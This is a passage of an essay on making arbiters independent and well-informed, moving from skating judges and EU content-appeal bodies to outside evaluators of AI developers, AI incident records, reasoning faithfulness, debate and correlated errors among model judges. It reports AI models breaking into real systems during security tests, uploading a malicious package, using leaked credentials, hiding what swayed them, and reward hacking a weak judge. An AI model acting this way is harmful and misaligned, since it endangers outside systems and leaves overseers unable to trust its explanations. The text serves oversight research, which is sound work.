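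The penalty is also a weak defense against voters who have placed bets. Suppose a voter holds shares that will pay $20,000 if the answer is "No", and a dishonest vote would cost at most $500 in penalties. The dishonest vote is worth casting if it raises the chance of "No" by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Developers would recreate this problem if they trained or selected model judges for agreeing with other judges. A safer method is to reward judges for ruling correctly on cases with known answers, mixed in with the others so that the judges can't tell them apart.

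### National loyalty in figure skating

Pressure from an arbiter's own organization can bias them, as money can. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five figure skating judges ranked a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The five had allegedly agreed on this in advance. The French judge said that her national federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later retracted this.

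Zitzewitz had already measured such favoritism in a 2006 study. Judges marked skaters from their own country higher than the other judges did, by 0.45 of the typical standard deviation of marks for one performance. The other judges also gave higher marks when a judge from the skater's country was on the panel, which may reflect vote trading.

This second effect was smaller for each judge, but more judges produced it. The compatriot's mark rose about three times as much as each colleague's. On a panel of eight, if each of the seven colleagues adds one unit, together they add seven and the compatriot adds three. Striking out the compatriot's mark would therefore have removed only about 30% of the advantage, because the rest came from judges with no national tie to the skater.

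After the scandal, the International Skating Union, the sport's governing body, stopped revealing which judge gave which mark. It argued that a judge could then break a corrupt bargain without the other parties finding out. The US federation objected that secrecy would also prevent outsiders from spotting biased judges, and kept publishing the marks at its own championships.

Both arguments are plausible, so Zitzewitz tested which effect was larger. Because he could no longer compare individual judges, he compared the same skater's average marks with and without a compatriot on the panel, allowing for home advantage. His data covered 16 events from the two seasons before the change and 23 from the two seasons after. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew by about 20%.

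That increase was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, written for a general audience in Good Authority, Zitzewitz took it to suggest that transparency was the better approach, a slightly stronger conclusion than the data allow. Still, there is no sign that secrecy helped. Average panel size had also risen, from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's influence. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that he recommended publishing each judge's scores again and suggested a database that researchers could check for bias.

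Zitzewitz found the bias only where judges had discretion. It appeared in the marks for execution and artistry, but not in the points that a formula assigned for difficulty or in the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. Tighter criteria therefore give a biased arbiter less discretion.

Another consideration is who appoints the arbiters. National federations chose skating's judges and tended to pick those who had favored their own country most. In ski jumping, a central body chose the judges and preferred those who had shown the least bias. Ski jumping judges also offset their colleagues' favoritism, while skating judges reinforced it.

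### Outside evaluators at AI developers

An AI developer that judges its own model's conduct has a stake in the verdict, much like a skating federation, because an unfavorable one can delay a release or embarrass the company. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic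 can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

OpenAI followed a month later, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's agreement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest, which are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

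| Evaluator | Access | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with employee-like access | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
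| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo further agreed not to publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

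The other two OpenAI agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly supply findings to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may be excellent, but its role is closer to a consultant's than an arbiter's.

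Critics argue that the OpenAI program falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warned the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

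*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides some evidence of how METR's agreement with Anthropic works in practice. The evaluators reported that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out details that could speed up other AI developers.

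That may be a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. People trust an accountant's signature partly because other accountants would apply known rules to the same books. Evaluators of AI models lack settled rules like these, so readers have more need to see the evidence behind their verdicts.

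METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

SE Gyges had predicted that METR would not be a real check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR's public disagreement suggests that its ties have not silenced it, but doesn't address Anthropic's ability to withdraw its authority.

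Separate funding only partly protects an evaluator's independence. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But both need access that only the developer can grant. Transluce hopes to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, on terms still to be settled, and displeasing OpenAI with its first report could jeopardize that work. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns, but skating's experience is a reason to have someone else make that decision.

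### Whether model judges favor their own family

A model that judges another model from the same developer is in a similar position to a person judging a compatriot. This arrangement is common. In Constitutional AI, a copy of the model criticizes the model's drafts, and OpenAI had one of its models read its coding agents' sessions. Because the two models have similar training, the judge may favor answers like those it would have written and miss errors that the other model also misses.

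Zhang and colleagues' test of OpenAI's Model Spec offers a first look at whether AI judges favor models from their own company. OpenAI's judge was the most lenient of the three, as one would expect if it favored its own family, but only by one percentage point over Google's. Anthropic's judge was by far the strictest, and it may be hard on a rival's models or strict with all models. The test can't show which, because every response came from an OpenAI model.

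Separating them requires each judge to rule on several developers' models, much as Zitzewitz compared the same skater's scores from different panels. Suppose Developer A's judge passes 70% of responses from Developer A's model and 60% from Developer B's, a gap of 10 points. Developer B's judge, given the same responses, passes 62% from A's model and 58% from B's, a gap of 4. The difference between the gaps, 6 points, is the two judges' combined favoritism. To divide it between them, an evaluator needs a third judge with no tie to either developer. If that judge finds a gap of 7 points, the other two each favor their own developer's model by 3.

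The first gap alone would have been misleading, since most of A's apparent favoritism reflects a real difference in quality. Even the full comparison depends on the third judge being sound. If all three judges favor long and confident answers, for example, only human rulings on a sample of the cases will reveal that shared bias.

### Fixing the judge in advance

Hall proposes to remove one source of bias by choosing the model judge before anyone knows which answer it will give. Whoever creates a prediction market would specify the criteria, the exact model version and prompt, and the sources the model may consult. A blockchain would hold a permanent record of these choices, which traders could inspect before betting. The model would later run as specified, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

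The proposal's publisher, a16z crypto, belongs to a venture capital firm that invests in the sector, and Hall advises blockchain companies. The argument still deserves attention. Hall acknowledges that the model may misread an article or invent a fact, and that someone may plant a false story in a source it relies on. He thinks traders can live with errors if they know how the model tends to behave, because "it has to be predictable" rather than perfect. He recommends starting with low-stakes contracts and letting people decide which models to trust.

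But predictability requires reproducible outputs, and recording the model's name and prompt does not guarantee them. Language models' outputs are usually partly random. If the judge answers "Yes" in 70% of runs on a close case, a single run leaves the payout partly to luck. Someone who wanted a "No" could run it five times in private, get at least one "No" about 83% of the time, and report only that result. The company that hosts the model may also retire that version before a long contract ends, and a web search may return different pages on different days. A workable scheme would need a model that outsiders can run, saved copies of the evidence, and a fixed number of runs, all of which count.

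With those additions, the idea suits AI evaluation well. A developer that names its judge and prompt before a test can't try several afterward and report the most lenient. Traders in a market need to see the prompt in advance, but a developer that knows how the judge works could train its model to score well with that judge. An outside evaluator could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt before the test and the prompt itself afterward. Anyone could then confirm that the prompt had not changed, and the developer would have had no chance to train against it.

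### Checking an arbiter's independence

Before anyone relies on an arbiter, the public should know who appointed and paid it, whether it has a stake in the answer, and what evidence it requested but did not get. Transluce set a good example by promising to report refused requests. Each ruling should carry the name of whoever made it, or at least a lasting identifier, so that outsiders can look for patterns.

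Recusal means that an arbiter with a stake in a case takes no part in deciding it. On Polymarket, this would require voters to reveal which accounts they own. The skating results suggest that a conflicted member should leave the panel altogether, because a member who abstained on only one performance could still trade votes with colleagues.

Rotation deals with ties that develop after arbiters are chosen. A team that spends years inside one company makes friends there and comes to depend on being invited back. But it also learns where to look, so replacing a third of the team each year is probably better than replacing all of it at once.

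An arbiter should be able to issue an unwelcome ruling without losing its income or its access. To protect that income, developers could pay into a common fund before any assessment begins, and an independent body could choose the evaluators. Access is harder to protect, because only a binding contract or a law would stop a developer from shutting out an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

If models serve as judges, at least one should come from a company other than the developer of the AI being judged. A rival's model may not be neutral either, so it helps to use two models from different companies and have people decide the cases where their verdicts differ. The developer's own model can still take part, as long as its approval alone is never enough to clear a case.

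## Assembling the evidence and hearing both sides

Even an independent arbiter can rule only on the evidence it sees. In football, neither team controls the footage, so neither can hide an unfavorable angle. In most other institutions, the party being judged holds the evidence. A social media platform holds the post it deleted, for example, and an AI developer holds the logs of what its model did. The party being judged can therefore look at the evidence before deciding how much of it to give the arbiter.

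Even a cooperative party can miss things in its own files. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30. The automated search had skipped some transcripts, which staff found in August because they were gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

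### Appeals Centre Europe

The European Union has tried to give outsiders a right to such evidence. Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms moderate content, lets users appeal a platform's decision to an independent body certified by a national regulator. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Platforms don't have to obey its rulings, but they must engage with it in good faith.

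A user starts by filling in a form. Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* allow 3,500 characters for the user's side. If the dispute is within the Centre's scope, the Centre asks the platform for the content. For a suspended account, this is the last post that led to the suspension. The platform has 30 days to send it. Without a limit, a platform could stall a case forever by not replying.

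If the platform sends the content, reviewers decide whether it followed its own policies. If it doesn't, and the dispute is about a post the platform left online, reviewers may follow the user's link and judge what they find there. Otherwise the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favor because the platform didn't send the content.

Most of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are now made by default. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 10,200 decisions, and in 7,378 of them (72%) the user won by default because the platform sent no content. In the rest, the Centre saw the content and overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times (59%) and upheld it 1,193 times.

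The platforms' cooperation depended heavily on the type of dispute.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Rulings after seeing the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The removal of the user's own post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A reported post left online | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

In the few suspension cases that reviewers could examine, the platform was usually right. If the unseen cases were similar, most of the users who won by default would have lost on the evidence. Nobody knows whether they were similar, because the platforms determined which cases the Centre could examine. Adding defaults to reversals would give users a success rate of 88%, but that would count every case in which a platform stayed silent as a mistake. Even the 59% covers only decisions that somebody challenged.

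Users with suspended accounts were unhappy despite winning. They wanted their accounts back, and a default decision doesn't oblige the platform to restore them. It doesn't clear their names either, since nobody has looked at the post. Eder, Russo and colleagues point out in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a well-reasoned ruling can help a user decide whether to go to court, but a default decision contains no such reasoning. The Centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

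Platforms sometimes send nothing, saying they can't find the post, and sometimes send the text of the user's profile instead. They also argue that suspending someone for repeated violations is a response to "behaviour" rather than content, and so falls outside Article 21. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by the certified dispute bodies, replies that each strike against an account comes from a particular post, which a reviewer can examine. The dispute bodies depend on fees from platforms, so they benefit from a broad reading of the law, but their argument is sound where the strikes were for posts.

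The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, told a reporter that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*). That may be partly true, since Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, write that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. Like the Centre, User Rights has trouble getting information from platforms. When it needed a platform to supply the restricted content, it decided 66% of cases on the basis that information was missing, nearly always for the user. YouTube sent the Centre nothing before the Centre's first report in 2025, but began sending content after the two agreed on terms for sharing data.

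### Default decisions for AI developers

An evaluator or regulator could apply the same rule to AI developers, so that a developer that withholds its logs loses the case. This is appealing because a developer whose logs support it would have good reason to hand them over, so the arbiter could treat a refusal as a bad sign.

But the incentive works only if the penalty for a default is at least as severe as the penalty for the worst conduct the logs could reveal. Suppose a customer complains that an agent opened a file without permission, and losing the case would delay the developer's next release by two weeks. The developer's logs show that the agent also copied passwords, which would mean a 12-week delay. If the penalty for a default is also two weeks, the developer can avoid ten weeks of delay by withholding the logs.

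Appeals Centre Europe's experience suggests that default rulings achieve little when they have few consequences for the losing side. Defaults made up nearly two-thirds of users' wins in the Centre's first report, according to Courthouse News, and 81% in its second. The comparison is rough, because the two reports overlap and the Centre took no suspension cases until June 2025, late in the period the first one covers. Still, the Centre says that the share of cases in which it receives content has stopped rising.

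A more basic problem is that a default decision doesn't establish what the model did. A user who wins by default might get an account back, but the engineers who have to fix the model and other customers running the same version still need to know what went wrong. A developer or regulator who recorded the default as misconduct would also distort any count of how often the model misbehaves.

The arbiter could avoid this by separating the finding from the consequence. The finding would be "not established, because the developer withheld the record". The consequence might be that the developer can't use the model for that kind of work until the logs arrive, at which point the arbiter reopens the case.

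The rule must also require developers to keep logs. Otherwise a cautious developer would record less and truthfully say it had nothing to hand over. The ODS Network asks platforms to keep, for at least 360 days, the material on which they based a permanent suspension. A similar period for AI agents would have to allow for misconduct discovered late, such as a January incident that Anthropic found in August.

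Developers can have good reasons for withholding logs. A transcript may contain a patient's medical questions or a customer's unreleased code. Logs of a cyberattack may contain stolen credentials and a working method that others could copy. Platforms make a similar argument, citing European privacy law. The dispute bodies answer that the law permits sharing for this purpose. They also propose that anyone requesting extra material explain why the case needs it, and that anyone refusing a request give reasons specific to the case.

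Most of these concerns are about publication, and an arbiter can inspect a log without publishing it. The agreements between developers and assessors, with their terms on redaction, already treat access and publication separately. Anthropic, for example, agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. Where even the arbiter shouldn't see a name, the developer can replace it with a consistent label, such as "Customer 1", to keep the sequence of events clear. It would then be fair to enter a default against a developer that refuses even a secure inspection.

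### What a record of AI conduct should contain

The dispute bodies have drafted a list of what platforms should send them and why a reviewer needs each item. They want the original post, without trimming, blurring or translation, along with its caption and any thread it belongs to, so that reviewers see what the user saw. A reviewer judging an AI agent would similarly need to see the information the model had when it acted.

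The most serious of Anthropic's incidents shows why each part of such a record matters. In a practice exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computer. A configuration error let it reach the real internet, where it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

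| Item | Why the arbiter needs it | In the Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | To know what people asked for and what they ruled out | The prompt said there was no internet access, but did not say which systems were in scope |
| Context | To know what the model could take into account at each step | The session was so long that the software twice condensed its earlier parts, and the model's answers about real-world harm shifted after the second time |
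| Actions | To establish what happened, and in what order | The log has nearly 1,900 numbered actions |
| Tool results | To know what the model learned from each action | Separate copies of the model, shown the results one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems |
| Reasoning text, where available | To see the reasons the model gave at the time | The model kept writing that it was in a simulation |
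| Model version and safeguards | To attach the ruling to the right system | In a simulated rerun, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30% |
| Criteria in force | To judge the conduct by the text that applied that day | The arbiter would need the exercise's rules and Anthropic's behavior specification as they stood at the time |

The arbiter should get the raw log as well as any summary, because a summary written by the developer is part of the developer's case. To show that a log wasn't edited later, the developer could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of it with an outside body soon after the run.

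### What a model's own explanation is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An arbiter will be tempted to rely on it because it looks like a record of the model's motives.

In a common test of faithful reasoning, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites two such results. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. A 2026 study of 12 open-weight models found that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

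An arbiter should also ask for the model's reasoning text, not just its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed a model. Someone who read only the final answer would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them. In 11.8% of the cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its answer nor its reasoning, so a motive may have influenced a model even if it appears in neither text.

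A model's reasoning can also mislead by sounding responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source when the task requires it. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning traces on opposing sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A monitor that saw only the reasoning would see a model being careful about safety, and would need the original instruction to notice that the model had switched tasks.

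Explanations given afterward are even weaker evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) concludes that they are better read as plausible text than as a record of how a model reached its judgment. In the study, six leading models tried to pick out the answer written by a teenager, then learned which one it was and explained their choices. The model that most often wrote about stereotyping, in 68 of 114 explanations, was also the most influenced by stereotypes.

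Anthropic's first ruling on the Mythos 5 incident went wrong because the company treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as enough evidence that it believed this. Staff later regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". To test the explanation, they reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package and added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

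Questioning the model didn't settle the matter either. It first put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding at 5%. It admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer was private and in 13% otherwise. Its reasoning would also have fooled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated.

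Researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning text and follow-up answers, so Anthropic still trusts these more than its other methods, such as reruns and readings of the model's internal activity. Reasoning text is useful when it contains an admission. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, which makes it hard to argue that the model thought the target was fictional. Excuses deserve more suspicion, and an arbiter could guard against a persuasive one by forming a provisional view from the instructions, actions and tool results before reading the model's reasoning.

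### Letting each side answer the other

An arbiter may struggle to follow even a complete record, especially one that runs to thousands of actions. The parties can help by pointing to the important parts and challenging each other's accounts.

European dispute bodies have a simple version of this. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. In 2025, platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another, so the step depends on someone at the platform reading the explanation. Some platforms may also have found it easier to give in than to argue.

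AI safety researchers have proposed a more ambitious version of hearing both sides, called debate. Irving and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem alone. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which should give the honest side the advantage.

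By 2024, experiments had shown that how much debate helps a judge depends on what the judge can see. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not, and debate helped the judge find the right answer. A team led by Zachary Kenton gave the judge the same information as the debaters in many of its tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

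Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the new experiments with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked each about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

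Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge could question a single model that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. Accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Hearing both sides evidently helped people correct mistakes. But the debate group started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve, and four in ten of its members still ended up with the wrong answer.

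Debate had mixed effects when models did the judging. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start from a false belief. Among those judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Some model judges seem to use a debate to find support for what they already think.

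*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps a model judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a setup where the proposer argued alone.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of bad solutions the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points without making it reject many more good ones. The successful pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. For example, if a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through the program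 on that input. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough and would take much less computation.

Debate may matter more during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In RLAIF, an AI model supplies the training reward. The judge ruled eight times on each solution. If six of the eight rulings favored the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each gained only at the other's expense.

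Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training against an answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more important because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

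The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped. Unlike Elasky's team, Kenton and colleagues found rebuttals useful. When they made the judge even weaker, an extra round made up for the lost ability.

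All three studies used questions with known answers, unlike the question of whether an agent was reckless. Elasky and colleagues say their result may not carry over to matters that a program can't check. But disputes about conduct also contain factual claims. If Mythos 5's advocate argued that the model had no sign it was on the real internet, a critic could cite the reasoning before action 81, where the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", and the judge could check the quote in seconds.

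A hearing on an AI agent's conduct should require both advocates to cite a log entry for every factual claim, and the judge to open those entries before ruling. Both advocates should have the same record and word limit. The advocate who criticizes the conduct should be free to agree that it was acceptable, since a critic who must always object will sometimes have to invent a fault. Even when the facts are clear, the advocates may disagree about how much risk was too much, and the judge has to decide that under the criteria.

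## Making the first ruling: one judge, a panel, or a model with escalation

The simplest way to rule on a completed record is to give it to a single arbiter, but the result may then depend on who gets the case. Researchers call this variation noise, as distinct from bias, which pushes rulings in one direction. If one judge grants 80% of similar requests and a colleague grants 20%, the two may be right on average, but an applicant assigned to the second judge is still much less likely to succeed.

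### Noise between judges

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared US asylum decisions at four levels: the interview with an asylum officer, the immigration court, the administrative appeals board and the federal courts of appeals (Taylor, *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*). Clerks assign many claims at random, so over time officials in the same office should see a similar mix of strong and weak claims. Large differences in how often they grant asylum therefore probably come from the officials themselves.

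Female immigration judges granted asylum 54% of the time and male judges 37%, according to a chart by Pickens (2019), *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*, which uses figures from Ramji-Nogales and colleagues. Among judges who had worked for a nongovernmental organization, the rates were 64% for women and 43% for men. These averages pool judges from different courts, so some of the gap may reflect where women and men sit. Grant rates also don't show which judges are right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and a more independent appeals process rather than quotas to even out the rates.

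Tighter criteria can reduce noise. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared US federal judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87, the average prison sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Federal guidelines then restricted judges' discretion, and the gap narrowed. Judges regained some of that discretion when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory after almost two decades, as Yang (2014) recounts in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*

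Courts don't normally give the same case to dozens of judges, but researchers can do this with exams. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginner-level German law exams. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. Only 42% of marks fell within a point of the average for that answer.

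Noise also complicates tests of model judges, because the human ruling used as the answer key may be one person's opinion. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on tasks such as spotting harmful output and found that the best agreed closely with human assessments, but only one annotator had labeled each example. Nagl and colleagues made a better comparison by collecting three blind reviews of each exam answer and checking whether a model differed from the human graders more than they differed from one another. On answers written by people, two of six model judges did well enough to replace one reviewer.

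### What a panel adds

The usual remedy for noisy judgments is to ask more judges. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated.

- All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases.
- Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4% of cases.
- The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases.

With five such judges the figure is 94.2%, and it keeps rising as the panel grows. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which depends on two assumptions.

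One condition for a panel to help is that each judge is right more often than not. If each judge is right only 40% of the time on a type of case, a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time, so adding judges makes the ruling worse. This could easily happen where the wording of the criteria misleads most readers.

The other assumption is that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If all three always err on the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, exactly like a single judge, and the other two are a waste of money. Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians place them with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same cases. For a panel of n judges,

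effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent votes. The formula also sets a ceiling of 1/r, so at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two. (Effective votes measure how much independent information a panel holds. They don't directly predict how often its majority will be right.)

### Why model judges err together

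A panel of model judges seems to be worth closer to one independent vote than to one per judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers questions such as whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their majority view counted as correct. On the main set of questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes.

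The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An organization can rely on the best judge instead of a panel only if it has enough cases with known answers to identify that judge.

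Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases. Groups of people drawn from the same data were worth roughly four to six independent votes. That estimate is rough because Kohli treated the people as interchangeable, but it suggests that human errors also overlap, though less than the models' errors do.

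Those models are now old, and better ones don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

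Using judges from different companies doesn't help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies correlated with one another about as much (0.42) as three Gemini models did (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. It also reports that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

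Similar training is the most obvious possible cause. Developers train their models on much of the same text and refine them with similar methods, so the models may pick up the same blind spots. Hossain and colleagues could not confirm the cause, and training three small models as judges with one common method slightly lowered the correlation.

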